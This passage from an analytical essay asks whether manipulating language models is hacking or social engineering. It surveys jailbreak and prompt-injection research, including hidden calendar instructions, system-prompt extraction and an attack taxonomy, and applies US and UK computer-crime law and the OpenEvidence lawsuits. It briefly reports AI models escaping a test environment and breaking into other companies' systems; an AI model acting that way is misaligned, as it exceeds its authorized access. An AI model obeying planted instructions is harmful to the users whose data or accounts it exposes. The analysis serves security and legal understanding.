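| Forged document | None, if the agent's job is to act on such documents | Usually no | Doubtful |
| Meaningless string | The model should refuse the request | Yes, if a refusal counts as a security boundary | Yes |
| Honest rewording | Disputed | Doubtful | Yes, if the developer did not want the result |

The hidden instruction is the strongest case of hacking. Neither the job applicant nor the sender of an email has any right to direct the agent, and this is clear even if no one has specified exactly what the model is allowed to say.

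The objection is also fairly weak in the case of the meaningless string. Adding gibberish doesn't change what the user is asking for, so a sensible rule would treat the request the same with or without it. If the model was right to refuse the plain request, it was wrong to answer the one with the string, wherever the exact boundary lies. The weaknesses in MITRE's overview include a failure to handle inputs that somebody has altered so that an automated system misrecognizes them. This describes a string that fools a classifier, although MITRE's own examples are images and audio.

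That argument doesn't work for the false credential, because a developer may well want a doctor and a member of the public to get different answers. A model that gives an impostor the doctor's answer may be following its rules, given what the user told it. The fault, if there is one, is that nothing checked the claim. MITRE has an entry for missing authorization checks, but it would apply only if the developer meant to restrict the answer to doctors rather than to take users at their word.

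The forged document is the weakest case of hacking. An agent that pays a forged invoice in the proper form is doing its job, just as a payroll program that pays for invented hours hasn't been hacked in the narrow sense. Even Schneier's sense fits badly, since forging an invoice is more like inventing expenses on a tax return than finding a loophole. The forgery would cross a boundary only if the company had told the agent to match invoices against orders and the forgery got around that check.

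The honest rewording is closest to Schneier's tax lawyer, who doesn't lie and uses what the rules permit. The missing specification also matters most here. Asking for a repair is arguably different from asking for a security review, and a developer could reasonably allow one and refuse the other. Unless the developer has said whether a repair is allowed when it reveals the same weaknesses, nobody can show that the user crossed a boundary.

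## The case for a new category

The honest rewording contains no lie and crosses no clearly defined barrier, so it doesn't fit well under either social engineering or hacking. People who want a new category point to cases like this. They also argue that many other attacks mix the two, because the attacker uses a social engineer's methods, such as a pretext, against a hacker's target, software running in many copies.

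Techdirt's *Social Engineering Meets Hacking With Prompt Hacking*, prompted by a contest to crack chatbots at the Def Con hacker conference, describes social engineering and hacking as "merging somewhat". But a combination of the two doesn't need its own category. If a burglar talks his way past a doorman and then picks a lock, we still call it burglary. The case for a new category is stronger if the combination has properties that neither social engineering nor hacking has alone.

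### Four properties said to be new

One such property is that the same trick can be replayed against millions of copies of a model, whereas a con artist has to fool each clerk separately. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single poisoned document can compromise every user whose application retrieves it, and that some computed strings work on several models. Replay is common for software exploits and less common for lies, although one phishing email can also reach millions of people. Copies of a model are more alike than those people are, but a model's answers vary, so even an exact replay can fail.

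Attackers can also automate the search for a trick that works, as in the $330 search that got past Anthropic's classifiers. Kellogg (2024) writes in *Application Phishing* that a model, unlike a person, "never gets suspicious of repeated attempts". Brodt and colleagues list a case in which the 482nd attempt on Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, extracted $47,000. "Never" is too strong today, because Claude Opus 4.6 became more guarded once it detected injected commands. But an attacker can usually start a new conversation, in which the model remembers nothing of the last one.

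The third property is that the target can't check who is speaking. A receptionist can ring the hospital to check whether someone is really a doctor, but a model that receives only text can't. This is the least convincing of the four properties because it depends on how the developer has set up the system. A developer can connect an agent to a staff directory, and a clerk without a telephone couldn't make the check either.

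Finally, a fix may change a model's behaviour for all users and across many tasks. Retraining one clerk does nothing for the others, but a new version of a model reaches all its users. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed people who attack models and had seen developers block their methods from week to week. One complained of "anodyne waffly answers", which the researchers consider a possible side effect of such fixes. Software patches reach everyone too, but a patch to one function is less likely to have a similar effect on the rest of the program.

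Each property has a precedent in hacking or social engineering, but a target that can be both copied like software and persuaded like an employee is unusual.

### Prompt hacking

Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, use "prompt hacking" to cover both jailbreaking and prompt injection. They ran a contest in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. Each challenge gave a model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence, and contestants had to make it print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

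Schulhoff and colleagues call the activity "hacking" but compare it to social engineering, and suggest that it may be just as impossible to stop: "you can patch a software bug, but perhaps not a (neural) brain". However, some of the contestants' methods had little to do with persuasion. ChatGPT often printed the set phrase and then kept writing, which didn't count as a success. One team solved this with a method that has no obvious human equivalent, padding its input with thousands of extra tokens so that the model had room only for the phrase.

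The word "please" was among the 50 most common words in the contest but was significantly rarer in successful prompts. The rules penalized long prompts, which gave contestants a reason to cut polite words, so this difference may not be evidence against the comparison with social engineering.

Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prompt Hacking of Large Language Models*, extend the term "prompt hacking" to prompt leaking, the extraction of a hidden system prompt. They divide jailbreaks into those that use social engineering and the meaning of words, and those that adjust individual tokens until the attack succeeds. The term therefore covers attacks made through the text given to the model, regardless of how they work.

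### Promptware

Brodt and colleagues, including Bruce Schneier, prefer the term "promptware" for prompts engineered to behave like malware by abusing an application's permissions and functions. They exclude conventional exploits, such as those that corrupt the memory of a program containing a language model, because prompts don't trigger them.

They describe promptware as a kill chain, a security term for the stages of an attack, any of which a defender might interrupt. The attacker first gets text in front of the model (initial access) and overcomes its refusals (privilege escalation). The planted text may then make the model look for useful data and tools (reconnaissance), store the instructions where it will read them again (persistence), and fetch new orders from the internet (command and control). The text may also spread to other programs or users (lateral movement) before the attacker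 achieves their goal (actions on objective). Attackers can skip or combine stages.

In a demonstration against Google Assistant, researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of the user without their knowledge. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an essay by the same team, compares such operations to Stuxnet and NotPetya, two of the best-known malware attacks.

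That comparison is fair for the structure of the attacks but not yet for their scale. Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 incidents and studies, of which at least 21 involved four or more stages and none involved more than five. Only two achieved command and control through prompts alone. Many of the 36 are demonstrations by researchers. The number of stages rose between 2023 and 2026, but that may partly reflect what researchers set out to demonstrate, and only three of the cases are from 2023.

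Promptware is also a weak case for a third category, because if these attacks are malware, they are a new kind of hacking. Social engineering appears inside the chain as one way to get past a model's refusals. The "privilege" gained at that stage is the model's willingness to do something it could already do, which is quite different from an administrator's account. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge the difference and offer the chain as a tool for structured thinking, "not a rigid taxonomy".

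### Six ways to subvert a model

Damianakis and Psounis instead hold the attacker's request fixed in PIAtlas, their October 2026 classification of prompt injections. The request might be for an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. They then ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They picture the model making six decisions before it acts: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in context and chooses a form of response. An attacker can interfere with each decision, which gives six classes.

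The last two columns of the table show how often each class appeared in 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and in 4,000 attacks sampled from a contest whose entrants could adapt to a simulated assistant's defences. An attack can belong to several classes.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Defence aimed at it | Benchmarks | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The command itself | Training the model to rank instructions by source | 99% | 99% |
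| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Separating instructions from data | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | Decoding the text before checking it | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Training against persuasion, and checking authority outside the prompt | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | Training the model to behave the same in any scenario | 14% | 4% |
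| Output coercion | The form of the answer | Checking the answer | 8% | 12% |

A text belongs to the social engineering class if it gives a claim about the speaker or the real world as a reason to comply. The claim doesn't have to be false, so the class is broader than the NIST definitions. A user's claim to be a doctor belongs to this class, but an instruction for the model to play a doctor is scenario framing. The theatrical view of models includes a similar distinction between misinforming a character and assigning a new one.

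A bare command in a CV is only instruction manipulation. If the applicant adds that the recruiter has already approved it, the text is also social engineering. The meaningless string is usually obfuscation, and forged reasoning is structural spoofing. A forged invoice that contains no instruction falls outside the scheme, because Damianakis and Psounis classify only text that overrides somebody's instructions. The honest rewording also fits awkwardly, since the user changes the request itself.

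If this is right, we have to decide separately whether each part of an attack is social engineering or hacking, and one email can contain several parts. The EchoLeak email, for example, combined disguised instructions with a pretext about compliance.

The six classes are less certain. Damianakis and Psounis call them "a heuristic approximation", and the six decisions are a simplified description of behaviour. Nobody has located those decisions inside a model. They compared their scheme with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier ones and found none that required a seventh class, but they did the matching themselves. They concede that merging social engineering with scenario framing would make sense. The conclusion about the original question would still hold with a different number of classes, as long as attacks work through more than one mechanism. The scam experiments suggest that they do, because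 a model's resistance to stories was partly independent of its resistance to commands.

The frequencies give OpenAI's view mixed support. Social engineering was more than twice as common in attacks on live defences as in the benchmarks, which fits OpenAI's account of attackers turning to pretexts. But those figures count attempts, and only about 2% of the contest's distinct entries succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis found social engineering in just two of 13 publicly disclosed incidents. Many of the 13 depended mainly on how the text reached the model or what hid it from people.

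### What practitioners called their own work

In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who attack AI models. They started with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees' employers included Microsoft, Google and a cannabis farm.

They had no agreed name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), four prompt injection and three hacking. At least 18 other terms came up, including alchemy, scrying and spellcasting. One person said it felt like hacking "in the sense of hacking at something with a machete".

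The interviewees' comparisons varied just as much. They most often described the model as a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to bypass. Others compared the attack to pushing an object into a corner, hijacking a vehicle or subjugating a servant. The study's title comes from those who called prompts spells and models demons. One interviewee thought this language kept people honest by reminding them that they were "messing around with things you don't understand".

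The fortress metaphor can fit social engineering as well as hacking, because people can get into a fortress by lying to the guards or by breaking the walls. Inie and colleagues conclude that many successful attacks resemble manipulation and social engineering, while others rely on computational features such as rare tokens.

The study is better evidence about the attackers' vocabulary than about the attacks. All the interviewees worked by hand and said they meant no harm, so the sample leaves out criminals and automated searches. It also includes Simon Willison and Riley Goodside, whom the researchers thank by name, so some of the people who used the term "prompt injection" may have helped create it. Still, the interviewees were among the most experienced attackers of the time, and neither older vocabulary was enough for them.

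### Old crimes and new targets

A sceptic can reply that a new target doesn't make a new kind of act, since swindlers who began using the telephone were still committing fraud. The telephone is an imperfect precedent, because it changed only how swindlers reached a person, whereas an AI agent replaces that person. Using a fake coin in a vending machine is a closer one, but a vending machine can't be persuaded with words as an AI agent can.

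The objection applies well to the forged invoice, because the forger does the same thing whether a clerk or an agent reads it, but poorly to the meaningless string, which would achieve nothing against a clerk. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a case in between, in which a drive-through customer orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. This kind of attempt is old, and the only new element is that language models fall for the equivalent when a human worker would refuse.

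A second, practical objection is that a new label can keep people from using existing defences and laws. A company that classifies an attack as "promptware" may not think to involve the staff who handle invoice fraud, and no prosecutor can charge anyone with "prompt hacking" if the offence in the statute is unauthorized access or deception.

Promptware is partly a counterexample on the engineering side. In the first version of the paper, Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026) complained that existing security frameworks deal with these attacks inadequately. Yet the later version recommends defence in depth, an established practice of protecting a system at several points in case one fails. When Brodt and colleagues applied the old stages to the new attacks, they found many defences against injection and jailbreaking, but few against attacks that spread and none against reconnaissance.

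Keeping an old label can also mislead people. Kellogg complained that the name "prompt injection" leads less experienced programmers to look for the kind of fix that works on SQL injection. Kellogg proposed "application phishing" instead, which borrows from social engineering. David C's "inherently confusable deputy" also adapts an old idea. The better new labels seem to be those that help people see which existing defences to try.

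### Different purposes, different categories

The disagreement shrinks if we treat categories as tools for particular jobs. The 44 earlier schemes that Damianakis and Psounis reviewed sort attacks by the attacker's goal, the route the text takes, the stage of the attack and several other things. These schemes can all be correct because each serves a different purpose.

EchoLeak already has at least three classifications. Microsoft recorded it as command injection, which suits a company that has to repair a product. Damianakis and Psounis break it down into manipulated instructions and a social pretext, which helps anyone testing a model against similar emails. Brodt and colleagues describe it as four-stage promptware, which helps a defender decide where to interrupt the next attack. A court would instead have to decide whether the sender's conduct matched the wording of an offence, and it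 could do that without settling how the model processed the email.

An engineer and a court can therefore classify the same attack differently. Some labels would still be wrong for any purpose, such as calling the meaningless string a lie.

On this view, the case for a new category is reasonable in engineering, where the mix of copying, automated search and persuasion affects what developers should build and test. It is weaker in law. A court needs a new category only if existing offences leave a wrong unpunished or punish something harmless, and an attack can be technically new without either being true.

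A label used for one purpose can also be misread as serving another. In March 2026, the law firm Foley & Lardner published an article titled *Prompt Injection: Social Engineering Attacks On AI*. The firm was describing how models behave, saying that they lack the defences people build up through life experience. A client who reads only the title could easily take it for advice on which law applies or which clause of an insurance policy covers the loss.

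## Hacking under computer crime law

To decide whether someone hacked a language model, a court compares what the person did with the wording of an offence, which in the United States usually comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The court doesn't have to settle what a model is. *Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer for Congress (Berris, 2023), repeats the popular account of the law's origin, in which President Reagan watched *WarGames* and asked advisers whether its plot could really happen. In the 1983 film, a teenager gets into the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal. Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 and has widened it considerably since.

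### Three offences

The CFAA covers seven kinds of conduct, and three of them could apply to someone who manipulates a model.

- The access offence is to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information from a protected computer. Courts count practically every computer on the internet as protected.
- The fraud offence requires the same kind of access, but with intent to defraud. The access has to further the fraud and get the offender something of value.
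- The damage offence is to knowingly cause the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorization. Even someone with permission to use the computer can commit it.

Under the CFAA, an attack causes damage if it makes data, software or a computer system less reliable or less available. The CVE definition of a vulnerability also includes lost confidentiality, but courts generally don't treat a leak as damage under the CFAA.

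Victims can also sue under the CFAA. Berris notes that most published decisions on the law come from civil cases, and that courts must interpret its wording the same way in civil and criminal cases. A lawsuit between two companies can therefore help determine what counts as a crime.

### *Van Buren* and the gates

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had permission to search a database of licence plates. In an FBI sting, he agreed to look up a plate for money. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorized access because his department allowed searches only for police work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

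The Court held that people exceed authorized access only if they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. It called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. Van Buren was allowed to access the licence plate records, so searching them for a bad reason didn't violate the CFAA.

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether a gate must be technical or can also be a contract or policy. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* therefore concludes that the Court only partly resolved the lower courts' earlier disagreement.

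That footnote matters a great deal for AI because developers' terms of use commonly forbid users to get around safeguards. If a contract can close a gate, almost any jailbreak could be a crime. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention a 2024 court filing in which OpenAI said that The New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with "deceptive prompts" that broke its terms. In later posts on prompt injection, OpenAI prefers the language of social engineering.

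Before *Van Buren*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr (2016) proposed a way to separate authorized from unauthorized access in *Norms of Computer Trespass*. He starts from seven federal cases in which guilt depended on whether the computer use was authorized, including one about an employee who used a work computer for personal reasons. Kerr distinguishes real barriers from "speed bumps". A login is a real barrier because it checks who the user is and keeps everyone else out. A speed bump only slows people down, and getting past it isn't trespass.

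### Kilovaty's argument, premise by premise

Kilovaty argues that users who manipulate a model into producing forbidden content commit the access offence. He calls this prompt injection, but his examples are jailbreaks. The argument has four premises:

1. A model's content restrictions are code that separates permitted output from forbidden output.
2. Bypassing such code is access without authorization, because the code is a gate in the sense of *Van Buren*.
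3. The text that the model generates is information obtained from a protected computer.
4. A user who deliberately engineers a prompt to do this acts intentionally.

The fourth premise is the easiest to accept. Nobody adds a computed string of gibberish to a question by accident, as Kilovaty points out. An honest rewording is much weaker evidence of what the user intended.

The first premise is wrong about most refusals, which are learned tendencies. Even a classifier isn't much like a login, because it checks what the text is about rather than who the user is. It usually gives everyone the same answer, so it doesn't separate authorized users from unauthorized ones. Kilovaty, who finds Kerr's distinction difficult to apply to AI, suggests that the law may need a new approach to authorization, based more on the user's state of mind and the nature of the content. That would be a considerable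 change, because the CFAA doesn't distinguish dangerous information from merely confidential information.

The second premise conflicts with the user's permission to use the model. A ChatGPT subscriber who gets a forbidden answer uses the same text box and the same model as one who gets a soup recipe. The same numerical weights produce both kinds of answer, so the model has no separate part for forbidden ones. This is at odds with the abstract of Kilovaty's longer article, where he writes that attackers reach "portions of the AI" beyond what the developers authorized.

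*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion from Kilovaty, calling it "a stretch" to treat such prompting as hacking under the CFAA. The user has only asked a question that the model will answer against its developer's wishes, without getting around an actual code restriction or faking a password. It argues that even retraining a model that anyone can download to remove its safeguards isn't hacking, because the developer has already handed over the whole model.

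The third premise is stronger. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that courts interpret "obtaining information" broadly, so merely seeing data is probably enough. Kilovaty thinks it makes little difference whether the information was stored or generated by the model. But the CFAA defines exceeding authorized access as obtaining or altering information "in the computer" that the user is not entitled to obtain or alter. If a model composes bomb instructions on request, a defendant could argue that there was nothing to obtain, because the instructions weren't in the computer in that form. Extracting a system prompt doesn't raise this problem, because the prompt is stored text.

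Kilovaty also relies on a comparison with SQL injection, which Kerr considers "unauthorized and illegal". The comparison works for a prompt that extracts another customer's records, since those are off limits however the attacker gets them. Kilovaty's argument is weakest for the jailbreaks that worry him most, such as prompts that produce a bomb recipe, because the recipe does not come from anyone else's account.

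### The answer for each type of attack

In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, written well before chatbots became popular, Evtimov and colleagues (2019) applied the CFAA to hypothetical attacks on machine learning systems and found it unclear whether these counted as hacking. One of their concerns was that courts would struggle with acts that endanger safety, such as making a driverless car misread its surroundings.

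Siva Kumar and colleagues did the same for language models. They separate attacks that only get information out of a system from attacks that change or disrupt it, and direct attacks by a user from indirect attacks through planted text.

| Attack | Access offence | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, gets information | Yes if the attacker had no permission to use the model; uncertain otherwise | Unlikely, because disclosure isn't damage |
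| Indirect, gets information | Less likely, because an innocent user does the accessing | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Direct, changes or disrupts the system | Uncertain, and only if the attacker also obtains information | Likely if the attack interrupts the service or affects other users |
| Indirect, changes or disrupts the system | Uncertain, because an innocent user does the accessing | Possible, but intent and transmission are hard to establish |

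The uncertainty in the first row is about what counts as an "area" of a model. Parts of the *Van Buren* opinion suggest that someone has to enter a forbidden area. A user who types into the permitted text box and persuades the model to reveal a secret has not entered one. Siva Kumar and colleagues compare this to a thief who speaks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing confidential information. They call that social engineering, which seldom leads to liability under the CFAA. Other passages suggest that obtaining information located in a forbidden area is enough, even from outside, in which case the thief would also be liable.

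They also say that regarding a model as one powerful database, with no separate areas, would increase liability. It seems at least as likely to reduce liability, because a user with permission to query the whole database couldn't enter a forbidden part of it.

The main precedent for the damage offence is a dispute between a builder, Pulte Homes, and a labour union whose campaign of calls and emails overwhelmed the company's systems. A federal appeals court held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or reduces the owner's ability to use it. A jailbreak that affects only the attacker's own conversation hardly does either. A prompt that corrupts the model's answers to other users might cause damage, but it could be difficult to prove that the prompt caused the change, because models can behave unexpectedly without any attack.

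A defendant might also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2008, the Boston transit authority sued students under the damage offence because they planned a conference talk on how to ride the subway free. The judge thought "information" in the statute had a technical meaning too narrow to cover a talk to an audience, but the parties settled before the court issued an opinion. Siva Kumar and colleagues doubt that a damage charge based on a plain English command would survive constitutional scrutiny. They still think there is a reasonable case that many of these attacks violate the CFAA, even when the attacker is testing security in good faith.

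### When the agent passes through the gate

Indirect injection is the clearest case of hacking in the technical sense, but Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that it escapes the CFAA. The attacker writes instructions in their own web page or email, which the victim's agent has permission to read. The agent also has the victim's credentials, so it is authorized to access every system it uses in the attack. Because the attacker never accesses those systems directly, no one exceeds authorized access, and the agent has no criminal intent.

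In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), even though he did not log in to each machine the worm reached. The case is an imperfect precedent for manipulating an AI agent, because the worm was Morris's own program, while the agent belongs to the victim.

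The second reply is a general rule of federal criminal law. Anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if they performed it directly is punishable as though they had performed it. An outsider who opened the company's files directly would commit the access offence, so under this rule it shouldn't matter if they instead sent an email like the one in EchoLeak and got Copilot to open them. Neither Khanna nor Siva Kumar and colleagues discuss the rule, though Siva Kumar and colleagues consider a similar theory in which the innocent user is the attacker's tool. They call that theory novel and aren't sure a court would accept it.

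The damage offence doesn't require the attacker to access anything, so it avoids much of the problem. One of Khanna's two doubts about it is whether ordinary language counts as "a program, information, code, or command". It probably does when the sender wants a machine to act on it. Siva Kumar and colleagues quote a court that defined the phrase as "something that can be sent to a computer to make it do something".

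Khanna also questions whether an attacker causes the transmission of a command to the victim's computer if the agent selects what to read and do. The answer depends on the facts. An attacker who emails a command to a particular company's assistant has sent it to that company's computer, but one who leaves it on a web page has a better defence, because the victim's agent retrieved it.

The bigger limitation is the meaning of damage. Khanna's examples of real injections include commands to delete backup directories, make a $5,000 payment and leak credentials. Deleting the backups is damage, but on the usual view leaking credentials isn't, and neither is a payment that leaves the system working normally. The gap is therefore narrower than Khanna suggests, and it mostly concerns attacks that steal information or money without breaking anything.

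A Lawfare article makes the opposite mistake. It jokes about emailing yourself an attachment that tells a legal review system to delete your messages from its database, and says this is "probably not even" a CFAA violation if you use your own accounts. Owning the accounts might be a defense to a charge of unauthorized access, but destroying data in someone else's database can still count as damage under the statute.

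Khanna would amend the CFAA so that exceeding authorized access includes compelling an authorized system to act outside its user's objectives. Without further limits, that could make criminals of people who run ordinary websites, since a page that steers an agent into buying travel insurance also gets it to do something its user didn't want. Khanna also proposes a civil duty of care for companies that deploy agents.

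When a person directs an attack, a court can examine that person's intent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses harder cases. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without direct human instruction. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during cybersecurity tests. If nobody told the models to break in, a prosecutor has to find the necessary intent within the company that ran them.

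Courts have punished hidden instructions without relying on hacking law. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* describes a Brazilian labour court's decision in May 2026 to sanction two lawyers who had put white text on a white background in a petition to manipulate the court's AI system. In August a litigant in Connecticut hid similar text telling any AI that reviewed the filings to agree with the litigant's arguments. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, report that the judge noticed the unusual white space while reading on paper. The judge sanctioned the litigant under rules that require people to certify that their filings are made in good faith. Those rules suit the conduct much better than the CFAA does, because the wrong was trying to mislead a court, and the judge didn't need to decide whose computer anyone had accessed.

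### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, brought the best-known lawsuits over attempts to manipulate a model. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accuses Mullie of impersonating a medical professional in Pensacola, Florida, by registering with that person's National Provider Identifier, a number given to American health professionals. It alleges that he then tried dozens of times to get the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, sometimes hiding the request in ordinary medical questions.

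In its complaint, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had misappropriated its trade secrets, violated the CFAA, broken the terms of use, competed unfairly and circumvented technical protections in violation of copyright law. It compared the attack to getting a soda company's recipe by sneaking onto its premises, which is trespass, or by impersonating a trusted co-worker, which is social engineering.

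Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a much less dramatic incident. According to the memorandum, the core allegations concerned a single 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot answered that the questions were outside its scope. Mullie was a licensed doctor in Canada, where doctors don't have American identifiers, and had registered under his real name. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's own technical lead had posed as a physician to open a Pathway account.

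Pathway's legal grounds correspond to OpenEvidence's claims:

- On trade secrets, OpenEvidence had not identified a secret or alleged facts showing that Pathway acquired or used one.
- On the CFAA, the law doesn't apply to public websites, and Pathway had obtained no computer information.
- On contract and unfair competition, the complaint failed to state a valid claim.
- On copyright, Pathway had not circumvented any technical protection and had not supplied others with tools for doing so.

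In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that collecting data from public web pages probably isn't unauthorized access, which supports the argument about public websites. But only a limited version of OpenEvidence was open to everyone, and the full version was for professionals. If the identifier opened the full version, requiring it begins to look like one of Kerr's real barriers. It therefore matters whether Mullie used a real person's number, as OpenEvidence alleged, or an invalid placeholder, as Pathway's account suggests, and whether the website checked the number. A form that accepts any number is more like a box that visitors tick to confirm they are adults.

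False registration details alone are a weak basis for a CFAA claim. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, researchers planned to test employment websites for discrimination by creating fake accounts, which would break the sites' terms, so they challenged the CFAA in advance. In 2020 the court concluded that merely breaking such terms isn't a crime under the CFAA.

OpenEvidence also alleged that Pathway came back after receiving a demand to stop, while OpenEvidence was still installing barriers against Mullie's account. That may have been its best CFAA argument. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company accessed Facebook's computers without authorization when it continued after Facebook had told it to stop. The decision did not bind a court in Massachusetts, but its reasoning doesn't require treating a model's refusal as a denial of access. Both of OpenEvidence's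 stronger arguments concern how Pathway got into the service, not what Mullie typed once inside.

The copyright claim has a similar problem. Pathway cited *Egilman v. Keller & Heckman*, in which a court held in 2005 that using a password without permission doesn't circumvent a protection, because the password works as designed. If that is right, a false identifier that a registration form accepts doesn't circumvent anything either.

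No judgment resolved these questions. OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity, an online platform for doctors, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the suit without prejudice, so it could sue again, and planned to pursue the allegations in a suit it had filed against Doximity in June. In a third suit, OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of breaking the terms of use to get information from the product. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025), the parties told a California court on 31 October that they had settled.

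The Doximity case lasted longer and became more hostile. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* records that in September 2025 Doximity asked the court to dismiss the case, and that in November two rivals accused OpenEvidence of "deceit, harassment and defamation". Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported on 20 October 2026 that the companies, which by then were suing each other, had settled. All three of OpenEvidence's suits therefore ended without a final judgment on whether manipulating a chatbot violates the CFAA.

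### Why trade secret law may fit better

The CFAA protects computers from unauthorized access, whatever is on them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects the secret itself from anyone who acquires it by improper means, including misrepresentation, theft and bribery. OpenEvidence's lawyer Stephen Broome, quoted in *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI Trade Secrets*, treated the two laws as more alike than they are when he said it was well established that trade secret law and the CFAA protect "underlying computer code".

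A company suing over a leaked system prompt can therefore rely on the lie, without having to show that a refusal is a gate or that a model has areas. The criminal law on trade secrets also covers anyone who obtains a secret by "fraud, artifice, or deception" for the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner, knowing that this will injure the owner. It punishes attempts too, so a person could be guilty even if the chatbot refused to reveal anything.

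Trade secret law creates other difficulties. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) describes the Pathway suit as an example of how hard AI makes it to protect proprietary information. The owner of a trade secret must take reasonable measures to protect it, and others must not be able to readily ascertain it by proper means. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether a system prompt can still qualify if the model freely gives it out. The answer may depend on how much effort it takes to get the prompt, which is hardly secret if the model reveals it to anyone who asks but might be if the model reveals it only after hundreds of devious attempts. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) cites the Pathway case among developments that have made settled trade secret rules less certain.

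The misrepresentation also has to help the attacker. If Mullie could have asked the same questions in the free public version, the false identifier may have made no difference. The questions themselves were mostly requests or commands and contained no false statement about who was asking. A defendant could describe them as reverse engineering, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly permits.

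Trade secret law is therefore a better fit when a user deceives a model or its owner to get confidential business information. It is irrelevant to most jailbreaks, because what the user gets, such as instructions for making a drug, isn't the developer's secret.

### The British alternative

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 depends less on whether a user is allowed into a given part of a system. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if the person entitled to control that kind of access hasn't consented to it. The offender doesn't have to obtain anything. British courts have convicted police officers under the Act for looking up records for private reasons, which is essentially what Van Buren did.

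The wording also narrows Khanna's gap, because an outsider doesn't have to get past an access barrier personally. An outsider who plants an email so that an assistant will fetch private files has caused a computer to perform a function in order to get access to data.

Section 3 covers unauthorized acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or the reliability of its data, or is reckless about doing so. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that a company's general consent to receive email doesn't cover messages meant to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who invites applications hasn't consented to hidden text that falsifies a score. The same court had held in 2002 that making a computer record information as coming from the wrong person affects the reliability of its data. Section 3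 might therefore apply even to some forged documents, although fraud would be a more obvious charge.

### What a prosecutor could charge

The table gives the likely result for each test case. The fraud offence has no separate column because it requires the same unauthorized access as the access offence.

| Case | CFAA access offence | CFAA damage offence | Computer Misuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| False credential | Probably not, unless it gets past a real identity check | No | Arguable if the developer reserves the answer for professionals |
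| Hidden instruction | Arguable if it extracts private data | Yes if it deletes data or disrupts a system | Probably |
| Forged document | No | Probably not | Possible under section 3 |
| Meaningless string | Doubtful for a user allowed to use the model | Only if it disrupts the service or affects others | Arguable |
| Honest rewording | No | No | Unlikely |

A user who falsely claims to be a doctor in a chat has typed into a text box they were allowed to use and has not bypassed any check. Telling the same lie at registration carries more legal risk if the service verifies professional identities and the user uses a real doctor's identity. This resembles logging in with someone else's password, and the risk depends little on the model's later answers.

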